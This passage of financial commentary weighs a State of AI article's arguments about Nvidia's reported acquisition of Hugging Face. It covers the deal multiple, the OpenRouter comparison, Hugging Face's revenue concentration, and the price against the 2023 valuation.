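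State of AI also suggested that the seller had not run a real auction, since buyers seldom get both control and a lower multiple. Huang later said there were other bidders, which counts against this. The article's comparison with OpenRouter doesn't support a discount either, because Stripe paid a much lower multiple for OpenRouter than Nvidia did for Hugging Face. State of AI explains the difference by saying Hugging Face is the more important business, which may be true, but a revenue multiple can't show it.

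The article more usefully questions whether Hugging Face's revenue will last, because a large share of what it earns from businesses reportedly comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. After the deal closes, Nvidia's payments to Hugging Face will only move money within one company, and Amazon and Microsoft may want to buy less from a business that Nvidia owns.

Outlets also compared the price with Hugging Face's last official valuation, which was $4.5 billion in 2023. The headline price is 2.9 times that valuation, and the $11.9 billion for stockholders is 2.6 times. The second comparison is fairer because the 2023 figure was the value of the company's shares and included no future pay for employees.
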